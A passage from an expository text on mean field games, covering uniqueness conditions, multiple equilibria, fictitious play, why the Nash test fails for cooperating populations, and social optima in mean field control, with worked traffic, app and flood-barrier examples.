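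Contraction becomes more useful if the modeller smooths the best response, so that players choose better actions with higher probability but not with certainty. A fixed point is then an equilibrium of the smoothed game and only approximates one of the original. But the condition for contraction can still be very hard to meet over long horizons. For the epidemic, with two states, two actions and 50 transitions, Guo and Laurière's bound on the reaction of the mean field exceeds 10³⁰. The true reaction is far smaller, but the theorem would only apply if the smoothed response hardly changed with the mean field.

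The other condition is Lasry–Lions monotonicity, which roughly means that an action becomes less attractive as more people take it. It requires that the transition probabilities not depend on the mean field, and that for any two different mean fields μ and μ′, at each time,

Σ [c(s, a, μ) − c(s, a, μ′)] · [μ(s, a) − μ′(s, a)] > 0,

where the sum runs over all states and actions and μ(s, a) is the share of players in state s who take action a. In the two-road game, the cost of road A never changes and the cost of road B changes by x − x′, so the sum is (x − x′)², which is positive.

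The proof of uniqueness is short. Suppose that μ and μ′ were two different equilibrium mean fields. Because the transitions don't depend on the mean field, a player facing μ could adopt the policy behind μ′, and her own states and actions would then be distributed as in μ′. Since that can't be better for her than her equilibrium policy,

Σ c(s, a, μ) · μ(s, a) ≤ Σ c(s, a, μ) · μ′(s, a),

where the sums now also run over time. The same holds with μ and μ′ exchanged. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives a sum like the one in the monotonicity condition, but with "≤ 0" where the condition requires "> 0". So there cannot be two.

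The theorem gives a unique mean field, though several policies may produce it if some states are never reached. *Finite mean field games* (2018) shows that "≥ 0" is enough for a unique equilibrium in its class of models, under one further assumption. Neither result covers the epidemic, where the risk of infection depends on the mean field.

### A game with three equilibria

Monotonicity fails when people want to do what others do. Suppose that everyone in a population chooses between two messaging apps, A and B, and that an app is more useful the more people are on it. This example is in payoffs, which players want to maximise. If a share x of the population uses A, then

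- a user of A receives 2x,
- a user of B receives 1 − x.

App A is the better product, since it pays 2 when everybody uses it, whereas B pays 1. There are three equilibria:

| Share on A | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Why nobody gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 1 | B is better, and everyone is on it |
| x = 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | the apps are equally good |
| x = 1 | 2 | 0 | A is better, and everyone is on it |

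At any other x, one app is strictly better and some people use the other. The exploitability, which is now the largest gain in payoff, is x(1 − 3x) for x up to 1/3 and (1 − x)(3x − 1) for larger x. It is zero at exactly these three points.

If we treat a payoff as a negative cost, the sum in the monotonicity condition is −3(x − x′)². This is negative whenever the two shares differ, so the condition fails.

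The equilibrium at x = 1/3 is fragile. If a few more people joined A, it would become the better app, and others would have reason to follow. But x = 1/3 is still an equilibrium, like x = 0 and x = 1, because the definition only covers deviations by a single player, who cannot change x. The definition also doesn't rank the equilibria, although everybody is better off at x = 1 than at x = 0.

Guo and Laurière give a dynamic example with the same structure, in which animals avoid predators by staying with their group. If several sites are tied for safest, gathering at any one of them is an equilibrium.

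### The continuous-time form

Much of the literature uses continuous time, where the two conditions become two differential equations. Suppose that a player's position X on a line changes according to

dX = α dt + σ dW.

She chooses the velocity α, and W is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter whose strength is σ. She pays ½α² + f(X, m) per unit of time, where m is the population's density, and a final cost g(X, m) at time T. Let u(t, x) be her lowest expected remaining cost when she is at x at time t. This is the continuous version of V_t in the epidemic. An equilibrium then satisfies

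−∂u/∂t − (σ²/2) ∂²u/∂x² + ½ (∂u/∂x)² = f(x, m), with u = g at time T,

∂m/∂t − (σ²/2) ∂²m/∂x² − ∂/∂x (m · ∂u/∂x) = 0, with m = m₀ at time 0.

The equation for u is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation and expresses the best-response condition. It runs backwards from T, because the player's remaining cost from a position depends on what can happen later. Her best velocity is −∂u/∂x, which points in the direction that lowers this cost fastest. The equation for m is a Fokker–Planck equation and expresses consistency. It runs forwards from the initial density and describes how the crowd spreads out and drifts when everyone uses that velocity.

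The equations are difficult to solve because each contains the solution of the other. Computing u requires knowing where the crowd will be, and computing m requires knowing how people will move. With finitely many states, both become ordinary differential equations, as Carmona and Wang (2018) note in *A Probabilistic Approach to Extended Finite State Mean Field Games*, but they still run in opposite directions in time.

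A special case of a model that Laurière presents can be solved by hand. Let each player want to be near the crowd's average position z, with f = g = ½(x − z)². Guess that z never moves. Then

u(t, x) = ½(x − z)² + ½σ²(T − t)

solves the first equation, as one can check by substituting it. The best velocity is z − x, so each player heads for the average at a speed equal to her distance from it. Those on the left move right and those on the right move left, and across the whole crowd the velocities average to zero. So z indeed stays where it started, and the guess is consistent.

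In this example, the equations for z and the best response have only one solution, so the equilibrium is unique. But the game is not monotone, because people are attracted to one another. So Lasry–Lions monotonicity, though sufficient for uniqueness, is not necessary.

### Cycles and averaging

Because an equilibrium is defined as a fixed point, a natural way to compute one is to start with some mean field, find a best response to it, work out the mean field that this response produces, and repeat. This process often doesn't converge, but if it does, and costs and transitions are continuous, the limit satisfies both conditions.

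Consider a shop with two checkout queues, where each customer prefers the queue with the smaller share of customers. In the only equilibrium, half the customers are in each. Suppose they first expect 60% to be in queue 1. The best response is queue 2, so everybody goes there. The best response to that is queue 1, so everybody switches, and they keep alternating forever. Each choice is a best response to the previous round, but everyone makes it at once, so the queue they choose becomes the crowded one. Mean field rock-paper-scissors, another game that Laurière and colleagues describe, cycles through all three actions for the same reason.

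Fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, prevents this by averaging. In each round, players respond to the average of all the mean fields so far, not just the latest one. In the shop, this gives:

| Round | Share who choose queue 1 | Average share so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.501 |

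The best responses still jump between 0 and 1, but each new one moves the average less, and the average converges to 1/2. Guo and Laurière therefore stress that the output of fictitious play is the averaged mean field, not the last best response.

One experiment compared several methods on a simulated concert room, a 15-by-15 grid in which people want to get close to two attractive spots without being crowded. After 1,000 updates, plain iteration was still oscillating at high exploitability. Fictitious play did much better, but with mild congestion the lowest exploitability came from online mirror descent, which adds up the estimated values of actions over all rounds and gradually shifts probability towards the better ones. With congestion ten times as strong and some randomness in people's movements, fictitious play reached an exploitability of about 0.17, while the better of two versions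 of online mirror descent reached 0.48.

Researchers have proved that fictitious play converges in two main classes of games, one of which is monotone games. For these games, Perrin and colleagues showed that exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/t when the averaging happens continuously, where t is the time spent learning. They conjectured a slower rate of 1/√t for the round-by-round version. *Finite mean field games* proves that the round-by-round version converges in its monotone models, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

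The other class is potential games, in which the costs of all actions are the derivatives of a single function of the mean field. For the two queues, with shares x₁ and x₂, this function is ½x₁² + ½x₂², whose derivatives x₁ and x₂ are the queues' costs. Moving the average a little towards the queue with the lower cost lowers the function, so fictitious play is a way of minimising it. *Learning in Mean Field Games: the Fictitious Play* (Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo, 2015) introduced the procedure to mean field games and proved that it converges for potential games. *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (2021) showed that, for a class of such games, exploitability after k rounds is at most of order √(ln k / k).

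In Meynard's version of fictitious play, the players average the actions taken at each moment instead of the resulting distributions. The procedure converges in potential games without monotonicity, even with common noise, as long as each player's cost is convex in her own state and action. Meynard regards fictitious play as both a computing method and an account of how a disordered crowd could reach an equilibrium that nobody knew in advance.

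When there are several equilibria, the starting belief determines which one the crowd reaches. In the game with two messaging apps, if people initially believe 30% will use A, then B looks better. Everyone chooses B, the average falls, and B looks better still, so x goes to 0. If they start from 35%, A looks better and x goes to 1. Fictitious play reaches the equilibrium at 1/3 only if it starts there and people happen to break the tie in the right proportions.

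Smaller steps don't help. For a similar game with smoothed responses, Guo and Laurière show that when the pull towards the majority is strong enough, the update moves away from the middle equilibrium however small its steps are. They also describe a method that can find such equilibria. It combines the equilibrium conditions into one function that is zero exactly at the equilibria, and minimises it by gradient descent. The method converges to an isolated equilibrium if it starts close enough to it and the costs and transitions are smooth enough. With suitable starting points, it can therefore find all three equilibria of the app game, including x = 1/3.

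## Why does the Nash test fail when players share interests?

A policy passes the Nash test if no player could gain by being the only one to change hers. This is a sensible test for players who each minimize their own costs. When players share an interest, the test can fail because every policy passes it, because players get stuck in an outcome they can improve only by changing together, or because each player leaves the others to provide something they all want. Fixing one of these problems may not fix another.

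The simplest case is a team, whose members all have the same cost. Team theorists call a list of policies person-by-person optimal if no member can lower the common cost by changing only her own policy. Huang, Sheu and Sun point out in *Mean Field Social Optimization* (2025) that this is Nash equilibrium in a game where every player's cost is the social cost, the sum of everybody's costs. A team-optimal list of policies achieves the lowest possible common cost, so no member can lower it further, and the list is always person-by-person optimal. The converse need not hold, which is why Salhab, Le Ny and Malhamé, in *Dynamic Collective Choice* (2016), call person-by-person optimality a weaker concept than the social optimum.

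### A test that everything passes

Suppose that the drivers in the two-road game stop caring about their own trips and care only about the average trip. If a share x takes road B, everybody's cost is

C(x) = x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² + 1 − x.

This is an hour if they all take B, and 45 minutes if they split evenly, which is the best they can do.

In the infinite population, the cost to a driver who uses policy p while a share x of drivers is on road B is now J(p; x) = C(x), which no longer depends on p. Every p is therefore a best response to every x. In particular, p = x is a best response to x and is also consistent, so every x from 0 to 1 is a mean field Nash equilibrium. Exploitability is zero for every policy, so an algorithm that looks for a policy with zero exploitability could stop at its starting point.

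Even absurd choices pass the Nash test. Suppose we add a third road that takes ten hours, and everybody uses it. A driver who switches to another road cuts her own trip to an hour or less, but the average stays at ten hours because she has no weight in it. She cares only about the average, so she gains nothing by switching, and everybody using the ten-hour road is an equilibrium.

The Nash test works for selfish drivers even though they can't change x either. Tembine, Le Boudec and colleagues (2008) point out in *Mean Field Asymptotics of Markov Decision Evolutionary Games and Teams* that a player's strategy can still greatly affect her own outcome. A selfish driver's cost, (1 − p) + p·x, includes this effect, which disappears when the cost is purely a population average.

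With finitely many drivers the test is not quite empty. Let k of the N drivers be on road B. If one more driver moves from A to B, the common cost changes by

C((k + 1)/N) − C(k/N) = (2k + 1 − N)/N²,

and if one moves from B to A, it changes by (N + 1 − 2k)/N². Neither change is an improvement only if k lies between (N − 1)/2 and (N + 1)/2. With 100 drivers, the only such split is 50 on each road. With 101, there can be 50 or 51 on B. If drivers randomise, the expected number on B must lie in the same narrow range.

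So the exact equilibria of the finite game are close to the best outcome, and as N grows, they converge to x = 1/2. But the gains that separate them from other outcomes shrink at the same time. The largest possible gain from one driver's move is (N − 1)/N², when everybody is on the same road:

| Number of drivers, all on road B | How much one driver shortens the average trip by moving to A |
|---|---|
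| 2 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 5.4 minutes |
| 100 | 36 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.36 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0036 seconds |

In every row, an even split would shorten the average trip by 15 minutes. But every arrangement of the drivers is an ε-Nash equilibrium for some ε below 1/N, because (N − 1)/N² is less than 1/N. Mean field theorists usually justify their solutions by proving that the solutions are ε-Nash equilibria of the finite game, with an ε that goes to zero as N grows. Such a proof would be worthless for these drivers, since all of them taking road B meets the same standard.

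Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, make this point for infinite teams in general. The team's cost is the limit of the average expected cost of its first N members. If m members change their policies, their own costs have a weight of m/N in that average. They also shift the average action by an amount of order m/N, which changes everyone else's cost only slightly if costs are continuous. Both effects vanish as N goes to infinity, so changing finitely many policies does not change the team's cost. Sanjari and Yüksel conclude that person-by-person optimality is "a weak condition" for an infinite team. Letting groups of a thousand drivers deviate together would not help, because a thousand drivers also have no weight among infinitely many.

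The Nash test correctly shows that one driver can't help by changing policy alone, because no single driver matters in an infinite population. But the drivers want to know which policy they should all adopt, and a good policy saves each of them a quarter of an hour compared with a bad one.

### Stuck at a local optimum

The game with two messaging apps shows a problem that arises even for two players. App A pays each of its users 2x when a share x of the population is on it, and app B pays its users 1 − x. Now let everybody care only about the average payoff,

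W(x) = x·2x + (1 − x)·(1 − x) = 2x² + (1 − x)².

If all N users are on B, each receives 1. If one of them moves to A, the average becomes

W(1/N) = 1 − 2/N + 3/N²,

which is less than 1 whenever N is at least 2. Staying on B is then a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone makes things worse. With two players, for example, the payoff would fall from 1 to 3/4. But if everybody moved to A, they would all receive 2.

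The players all want the same thing, so none of them is being selfish, and they may all know that A is better. They stay on B because the first people to switch would lower the average payoff. With 100 users, the average keeps falling until 33 are on A, where it is about 0.67, and it only gets back above 1 once 67 have moved. The Nash test checks one user's switch at a time, so it goes no further than the first switch, which lowers the average.

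Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing*, note that Nash equilibria of teams often correspond to locally optimal solutions. A theorem that proves an equilibrium exists, or describes its form, may therefore reveal nothing about the team's best policy.

The Nash test does work when a team has an optimal list of policies and the equilibrium is unique. An optimal list is always person-by-person optimal, so if only one list is person-by-person optimal, it must be the optimal one. This argument doesn't help in an infinite team with an average cost, because every list is then person-by-person optimal.

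### When convexity is enough

Finite teams have a more practical safeguard. In 1962, Roy Radner found conditions under which members who cannot improve the common cost one at a time cannot improve it together either. The theorem covers static teams, in which nobody's action affects what another member observes. As Sanjari and Yüksel state it, a list of policies is team-optimal if

- the common cost is a convex and differentiable function of the members' actions,
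- the expected cost cannot fall without limit,
- the expected cost stays finite after small enough changes to the policies, and
- the policies are stationary: given what a member observes, the derivative of the expected cost with respect to her action is zero.

The proof starts from stationarity, which means that a small change by any one member has no first-order effect on the cost. Because the cost is differentiable, the first-order effect of a joint change is the sum of the individual effects, so it is also zero. The cost is also convex, so a point where it is flat in every direction is a minimum. Krainak and colleagues later relaxed the requirement about small changes, which some applications do not meet.

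As an example, suppose that two managers in different towns order goods for a shared warehouse. Each sees only the unexpected demand in her own town, v₁ or v₂. The two demands are independent and average zero. If the managers adjust their orders by u₁ and u₂, their common cost is

(u₁ + u₂ − v₁ − v₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

The first term penalises a mismatch between orders and demand, and the others penalise large adjustments. The first manager knows nothing about v₂, so she expects it to be zero. If the second manager reacts in proportion to v₂, the first expects that reaction to be zero too, so her best choice is u₁ = v₁/2. By the same reasoning, the second manager's best choice is u₂ = v₂/2. The managers have checked only their own orders, but the cost is convex and differentiable, so by Radner's theorem no other pair of policies does better with the same information.

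If the players' common cost is convex but not differentiable, a Nash equilibrium may not minimize it. Suppose two people are carrying a table with its ends at heights h₁ and h₂, and want to put it on the floor, at height 0. Their common cost is 3·|h₁ − h₂| + |h₁ + h₂|, which is convex. If both hold the table at height 1, the cost is 2. If one of them lowers her end by a small amount d, the lower height reduces the cost by d, but the tilt adds 3d. Neither can reduce the cost alone, although together they could reduce it to zero. The cost has a kink where the two heights are equal, so the effect of lowering both ends is not the sum of the effects of lowering each one alone.

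Radner's theorem also applies to a version of the two-road team. Actions have to vary continuously, so suppose each of N members runs a delivery firm and sends a share uᵢ of her vans along road B. The common cost is C(x), where x is the average of the uᵢ. This function is convex, and its derivative with respect to one member's action is (2x − 1)/N, which is zero only at x = 1/2. For any finite N, the members can therefore find the best split by each considering only changes to her own share. In the infinite team the derivative is zero at every x, so they can't use stationarity to find the best split. Sanjari and Yüksel's condition for an optimal policy in a convex infinite team is instead based on changes by all members at once.

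The theorem does not cover the messaging apps, because their average payoff, written as a cost, is −3x² + 2x − 1, which is not convex. Without convexity, a person-by-person optimal policy may still be good, but there is no general guarantee. Salhab and colleagues study a swarm of robots that have to choose between several sites while staying close to the group. The cost is not convex, because a robot halfway between two sites does worse than at either. One could find the exact optimum by solving a separate control problem for each way of assigning robots to sites, but with 100 robots and two sites that means 2¹⁰⁰ problems. Salhab and colleagues instead compute approximately person-by-person optimal strategies. Their proof, which needed arguments specific to the model, shows that under some technical assumptions these strategies approach the social optimum as the number of robots grows.

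### Shared benefits and private costs

So far the players have had a common objective. More often, people share a benefit, but each person bears the burden of their own contribution. Suppose each resident of a town can give a day's work to a flood barrier. If a share x of residents contribute, every resident receives a benefit worth 3x days of work. A contributor's payoff is 3x − 1, and anyone else's is 3x.

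In an infinite population, a resident who contributes pays 1 without changing x, so nobody contributes and everybody receives 0. If they all contributed, each would receive 3 − 1 = 2. This is free riding, because each resident wants the barrier but would rather the others built it.

With N residents, one contribution raises x by 1/N, which gives the contributor 3/N. With two residents, both contribute, because each gives up 1 and gets back 1.5. With three, they are indifferent, and with four or more, nobody contributes. In a town of 100, a resident would get back 0.03 for her day's work. The work is still worth doing for the town, because all 100 residents receive 0.03 each, or 3 in total.

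The Nash test leaves exactly one outcome here, x = 0, whatever residents believe about one another. This may well be a correct prediction if residents are selfish. But it is no guide to what the town should do if its residents can agree on a policy, because the average payoff, 3x − x = 2x, is highest when everyone contributes.

Suppose the residents all adopt the average payoff 2x as their own objective, which removes the incentive to free ride. In a finite town of N residents, one more contribution raises that average by 2/N, so everybody contributes. In the infinite town, one resident's choice doesn't change the average, so every x is an equilibrium and the Nash test rules nothing out.

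If they keep even a little self-interest, the result is worse. Let each resident put a weight of 99% on the average payoff and 1% on her own. In a town of N, contributing changes her objective by

0.99 · (2/N) + 0.01 · (3/N − 1),

which is positive only if N is at most 200. In any town of more than 201 people, these nearly selfless residents leave the barrier unbuilt. Their concern for others enters through an average, in which each contribution counts for less as the town grows, whereas a day's work always costs a day.

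A resident who instead cared about the town's total payoff would contribute in a town of any size, since her day's work adds 3 to the total and subtracts 1. The total is N times the average, so the same outcome maximizes both, but the effect of one contribution on the total does not shrink as N grows.

### Multiplying the gains by N

This suggests that we might answer the whole argument by keeping Nash equilibrium and rescaling each player's gain. If one driver's influence on the average is of order 1/N, we can multiply her gain by N and then let N grow.

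For the drivers who care about the average trip, moving one of them from A to B changes N times the common cost by

N · [C(x + 1/N) − C(x)] = 2x − 1 + 1/N.

In the limit this is 2x − 1, the derivative of C. Moving a driver the other way gives 1 − 2x. Both are nonnegative only when x = 1/2. The extremes fail the test because moving a driver to B would lower the total at x = 0, and moving one to A would lower it at x = 1. The rescaled test is now the first-order condition for minimising C, and because C is convex, the only x that passes is the one that minimises it.

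The total change 2x − 1 is the sum of x − 1, the change in the moving driver's own travel time, and x, the change in everyone else's. When x = 3/4, a driver who moves from A to B saves 15 minutes but delays each of the ¾N drivers on B by 1/N of an hour, which adds up to 45 minutes. Huang (2018), in *Introduction to Mean Field Game Theory Part II*, calls this effect on others an agent's social impact.

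Huang, Caines and Malhamé (2012), in *Social Optima in Mean Field LQG Control*, built a method for dynamic problems on this idea. In their models, states change linearly and costs are quadratic. Each agent minimises the sum of her own cost and a term for her impact on everyone else. One way in which they derive this term is as follows:

1. Start from the policies that minimise the total cost, and let one agent change her control slightly.
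2. Add up the changes in her own cost and in the costs of all the others.
3. Set the total first-order change to zero, since the total was already at its minimum.
4. Replace the population's average state with a fixed path. The condition then describes the best control for a single agent with a modified cost.
5. Require that the path be the one that arises when all agents behave in this way.

The last two steps are the same as in a mean field game, and only the agent's cost is different. Suppose each agent has a state s, and let z be the population's average state. Her cost is (s − γz)² plus a term for effort, where γ is a number. A selfish agent aims for γz. If she raises her state by a small amount δ, the average over all N agents rises by δ/N, and the others' costs change by a total of −2γ(1 − γ)zδ. A cooperative agent includes this change in her cost, so she aims for (2γ − γ²)z. With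 γ = 1/2, a selfish agent aims for half the average and a cooperative one for three quarters of it.

When γ = 1, both targets equal z. Each agent wants to be at the average, and a small rise in the average hurts the agents below it exactly as much as it helps those above, so the selfish solution needs no correction. Huang, Sheu and Sun find this in a model of banks that lend to one another, where each bank's cost depends on the gap between its reserves and the average. In the limit of many banks, the social optimum and the mean field game have the same solution.

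Huang, Caines and Malhamé showed that, under their conditions, the method's strategies reach the social optimum as N goes to infinity. *Linear quadratic mean field social optimization* (2020) lists this work as an application of the person-by-person principle. Huang and Nguyen (2019), in *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Social Optimization with a Major Player*, applied the principle to a population with one major player and many minor ones, and obtained strategies that nearly achieve the social optimum.

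Rescaling also changes how accurate a result has to be. Huang, Sheu and Sun work with the total cost, which grows in proportion to N, and ask how much one agent could still reduce it. A bound that stays constant as N grows would be too loose. In the two-road team, moving one driver always lowers the total by less than one hour, if at all, so every arrangement of the drivers would satisfy a bound of one hour. For a class of nonlinear models, Huang, Sheu and Sun prove that an agent who deviates from their policy can reduce the total by at most an amount of order 1/N. In the two-road team, a bound of that order would allow only splits that differ from an even one by at most a fixed number of drivers, however large N is. The theorem assumes that certain equations have sufficiently smooth solutions, and they leave the question of when such solutions exist to future work. They describe the result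 as a necessary condition for being close to the social optimum, and a test of single deviations can't establish more than that.

### What rescaling cannot repair

Rescaling does nothing for users stuck on the worse app. When everybody is on B, one user who moves to A changes the total payoff by

N · [W(1/N) − W(0)] = −2 + 3/N.

In a large population she lowers the total by about 2, so B comfortably passes the rescaled test, although everybody would receive twice as much on A. Multiplying this change by N² or any other positive number would not help either, because it would still be negative.

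The rescaled test even accepts the worst outcome, x = 1/3, where the average payoff is at its minimum of 2/3. Because W is flat there, one user's move in either direction raises the total by only 3/N, which vanishes in the limit. A first-order condition can hold at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Also checking the curvature of W would rule out x = 1/3, but not the outcome where everybody uses B, which is a local maximum. This problem does not arise in the models of Huang, Caines and Malhamé, because the costs in those models are convex.

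Rescaling alone does not stop free riding either. If the residents of the town keep their own payoffs, contributing changes a resident's payoff by 3/N − 1. Multiplied by N, this is 3 − N, which is still negative in any town of more than three people. The test gives the right answer only if the residents first replace their own payoffs with the town's total. Salhab and colleagues make the same kind of replacement for their robots, whose person-by-person optimal strategies are Nash equilibria of a game with modified individual costs.

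Another possible refinement is to keep the ordinary test and choose the best equilibrium. This finds the optimum for a finite team, since the optimum is always an equilibrium. But comparing all equilibria by their common payoff already means solving the team's optimisation problem, and in an infinite team every policy is an equilibrium, so the Nash condition does not narrow the search. The method fails for the flood barrier because nobody contributes in the only equilibrium.

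Finally, one could let groups deviate. A group must make up a positive share of an infinite population to have any effect, and that share may have to be very large. If users care about the average payoff, more than two thirds of the population would have to leave app B together. If A gave its users a payoff of only 1.1x instead of 2x, more than 95% would have to leave. No fixed share below 100% is enough for every game.

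When people keep their own payoffs, allowing groups as well as individuals to deviate can rule out every outcome. At x = 0, any group of more than a third of the residents would gain by building the barrier together. If half the town did so, for example, each of them would receive 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5 instead of 0. But if anyone contributes, a single contributor gains by stopping.

For a team, the only deviation that always matters is one that everybody makes at once. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) describes the cooperative problem as the search for a common policy that minimises the social cost while the population's distribution changes with the policy.

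## What replaces Nash equilibrium when the population cooperates?

A policy π* is a social optimum if no other policy gives a lower average cost when the whole population adopts it:

J(π*; μ^π*) ≤ J(π; μ^π) for every policy π.

The quantity J(π; μ^π) is the expected cost of a representative player when everyone, including her, uses π. Because she is a random member of the population, it is also the population's average cost. Mean field control is the problem of choosing π to minimise this cost. It is also called control of McKean–Vlasov dynamics, after random processes whose movement depends on their own probability distribution. Here the policy determines the distribution, which affects how a player using that policy moves.

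Laurière and colleagues interpret the problem in two ways. The players may choose a policy together to serve their common welfare, or a central planner may choose it for them, as an engineer would for a swarm of robots that has to change formation. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* that when the representative player changes her policy, everyone else now adopts the new one too, so the distribution no longer stays fixed. The definition assumes that the others have agreed to follow her or that a planner decides for all of them.

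| | Mean field Nash equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on π | J(π; μ^π) ≤ J(π′; μ^π) for every π′ | J(π; μ^π) ≤ J(π′; μ^π′) for every π′ |
| What stays fixed when π′ replaces π | the mean field μ^π | only the rules of the model |
| Who changes policy | one player | everyone |
| Where consistency enters | as a second condition, which the best response must also meet | inside the objective, which uses the mean field that each policy produces |
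| Type of task | finding a fixed point | minimising a function |

Mean field control also assumes that all players use the same policy. Laurière's definition of a social optimum for N players lets players use different policies, which can lower the average cost slightly in a finite population.

A social optimum exists under weaker conditions than a Nash equilibrium. With finitely many states, actions and time steps, and with costs and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the mean field, J(π; μ^π) is a continuous function of π on a closed and bounded set, so it has a minimum. The proof doesn't need Kakutani's theorem or convex sets of best responses. A game can also have a social optimum but no Nash equilibrium. This happens in the two-road game when road A costs 1 and road B costs 0 if at most half of the drivers use it and 2 otherwise. The social optimum is x = 1/2, where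 half the drivers have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 1, for an average of 1/2. If fewer drivers use B, more of them have a cost of 1, and if more than half use B, the average cost is above 1.5.

There may be several social optima, but they all have the same average cost, so it matters less which one the population adopts than it does with Nash equilibria, which can differ greatly in cost. For example, in the game with two messaging apps, only one of the three equilibria, with everyone on A, is a social optimum. No equilibrium can have a lower average cost than a social optimum, because a social optimum minimises J(π; μ^π) over a set of policies that includes every equilibrium policy.

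### The best split between the two roads

In the original two-road game, if every driver takes road B with probability p, the average cost is

J(p; p) = (1 − p) + p² = (p − 1/2)² + 3/4.

The average trip is shortest at p = 1/2, where it takes 45 minutes. Drivers on A then need an hour and drivers on B need half an hour. In the Nash equilibrium, everybody takes B and needs an hour, so at the social optimum half the drivers save 30 minutes and nobody's trip gets longer.

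The social optimum is not a Nash equilibrium. If the others keep to p = 1/2, a driver who always takes B has a cost of J(1; 1/2) = 1/2, which is 15 minutes less than she would expect if she also kept to p = 1/2.

As before, the average is the same whether the drivers randomise or split permanently between the roads. But the two roads are no longer equally good, so if the same half of the drivers take A every day, they always have the longer trip. A planner who objects to this would have to add a fairness term to the cost.

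### The cost that a player adds for others

To see why the two solutions differ, let p change slightly and differentiate the average cost. By the chain rule,

d/dp J(p; p) = ∂J/∂p + ∂J/∂x = (x − 1) + p, with x = p.

The first term, x − 1, is what a driver gains or loses by moving from A to B while traffic stays fixed. It is the only term that matters for a Nash equilibrium. The second term, p, is the effect of the extra traffic on B. The sum is 2p − 1, which is zero at p = 1/2.

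If all drivers raise p by a small amount d, road B gets d more traffic, which adds p·d to the expected delay of the representative driver, who is on B with probability p. The rescaled Nash test gave the same sum, 2x − 1, by adding up the delays that one driver causes for all the others. So when everybody changes, the effect on one player equals the total effect she would have on the others by changing alone, scaled to her size.

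A selfish driver compares road A's cost of 1 with x, the length of her own trip on B. A cooperative driver compares it with 2x, which also includes the delay that she causes for the others on B. The selfish comparison leads to x = 1 and the cooperative one to x = 1/2. (A toll of x on road B would make selfish drivers face 2x as well.)

The same calculation works for any game with one time step and finitely many actions. If c(a, μ) is the cost of action a and μ(a) is the share of players who choose it, a small increase in that share adds

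c(a, μ) + Σ μ(a′) · ∂c(a′, μ)/∂μ(a)

to the average cost per unit of population, where the sum runs over all actions a′. The first part is what the players who choose a pay themselves. The sum is what they add to everyone's costs. Economists call such an effect on others an externality.

An externality can also be a benefit. In the game with two messaging apps, a new user of A receives 2x, and her arrival is worth another 2x to the people already there. On B, she receives 1 − x and adds another 1 − x for the others. A cooperative user therefore values each app at twice its payoff, so she ranks them the same way a selfish user does.

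All three equilibria therefore also satisfy the first-order conditions of the cooperative problem, though only x = 1 solves it. A method that improves the average payoff in small steps will reach x = 0 if it starts below 1/3. Meynard proves that, under very general assumptions, gradient descent on a mean field control problem converges to a Nash equilibrium of an associated potential game, whose costs include the externality. The social optimum is one such equilibrium, but there may be worse ones.

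### The extra term in continuous time

Carmona and colleagues derive the same correction for players who move continuously. As in the earlier continuous-time game, a player at position X is subject to random jitter and chooses her velocity, at a cost of half its square per unit of time. She also incurs a cost of f₀(X, μ) per unit of time and a final cost of g(X, μ) at time T.

Instead of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman and Fokker–Planck equations, Carmona and colleagues use an equivalent pair that follows one random player along her path. They introduce a second quantity, Y, which measures how much her remaining cost would rise if someone shifted her slightly to the right. Her best velocity is −Y. In a Nash equilibrium,

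dX = −Y dt + σ dW,

dY = −∂ₓf₀(X, μ) dt + Z dW, with Y = ∂ₓg(X, μ) at time T,

where μ is the distribution of X itself. The first equation runs forwards from the player's starting position and the second backwards from time T. The term Z dW adjusts Y as the random jitter unfolds, so that Y never depends on movements that have not happened yet.

At a social optimum, the equation for X is the same, but the equation for Y becomes

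dY = −( ∂ₓf₀(X, μ) + Ẽ[∂_μf₀(X̃, μ)(X)] ) dt + Z dW,

with Y = ∂ₓg(X, μ) + Ẽ[∂_μg(X̃, μ)(X)] at time T.

The new terms contain a derivative with respect to a distribution. If the people at position x all take a small step to the right, ∂_μf₀(x̃, μ)(x) is the rate at which this raises the cost of somebody at x̃, per unit of population that moves. X̃ is the position of another player drawn at random from the population, and Ẽ is the average over X̃. So the new term adds up how a small move by the player at X affects everyone else, and Y now includes the costs she imposes on others as well as her own.

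For example, let f₀ = ½(x − γz)², where z is the average position, so that each player wants to be near γz. If the players at x move right, z rises in proportion, which changes the cost of a player at x̃ at the rate −γ(x̃ − γz) per unit of z. The average of this rate over x̃ is −γ(1 − γ)z. Adding it to a player's own term, x − γz, gives x − (2γ − γ²)z, which is zero when x is at the cooperative target found earlier, (2γ − γ²)z.

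The extra term is zero when γ = 1, but a small change in the costs can make it nonzero. Suppose each player's cost is half her average squared distance from the others, instead of half her squared distance from their average position. Moving towards the others then lowers their costs as well as her own. This externality is exactly as large as her own term, x − z, so a cooperative player has twice as strong an incentive to move to the middle as a selfish one. A selfish player behaves the same under either cost, because the two differ only by half the variance of the others' positions, which she can't change.

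*Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations of the mean field game and the cooperative problem. The cooperative equation has an extra term, an integral over the population. If a player at x incurs a penalty equal to the density m(x) of the crowd around her, the integral adds another m(x). Cooperative walkers therefore avoid crowds as if crowding were twice as unpleasant, just as cooperative drivers count 2x for road B.

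These equations are first-order conditions, so a solution need not be an optimum. In the model of Carmona and colleagues, an optimal policy exists if f₀ and g are smooth enough. If f₀ and g are also jointly convex in a player's position and the distribution, the equations have exactly one solution, and it is the social optimum.

### Why the player's own state is not enough

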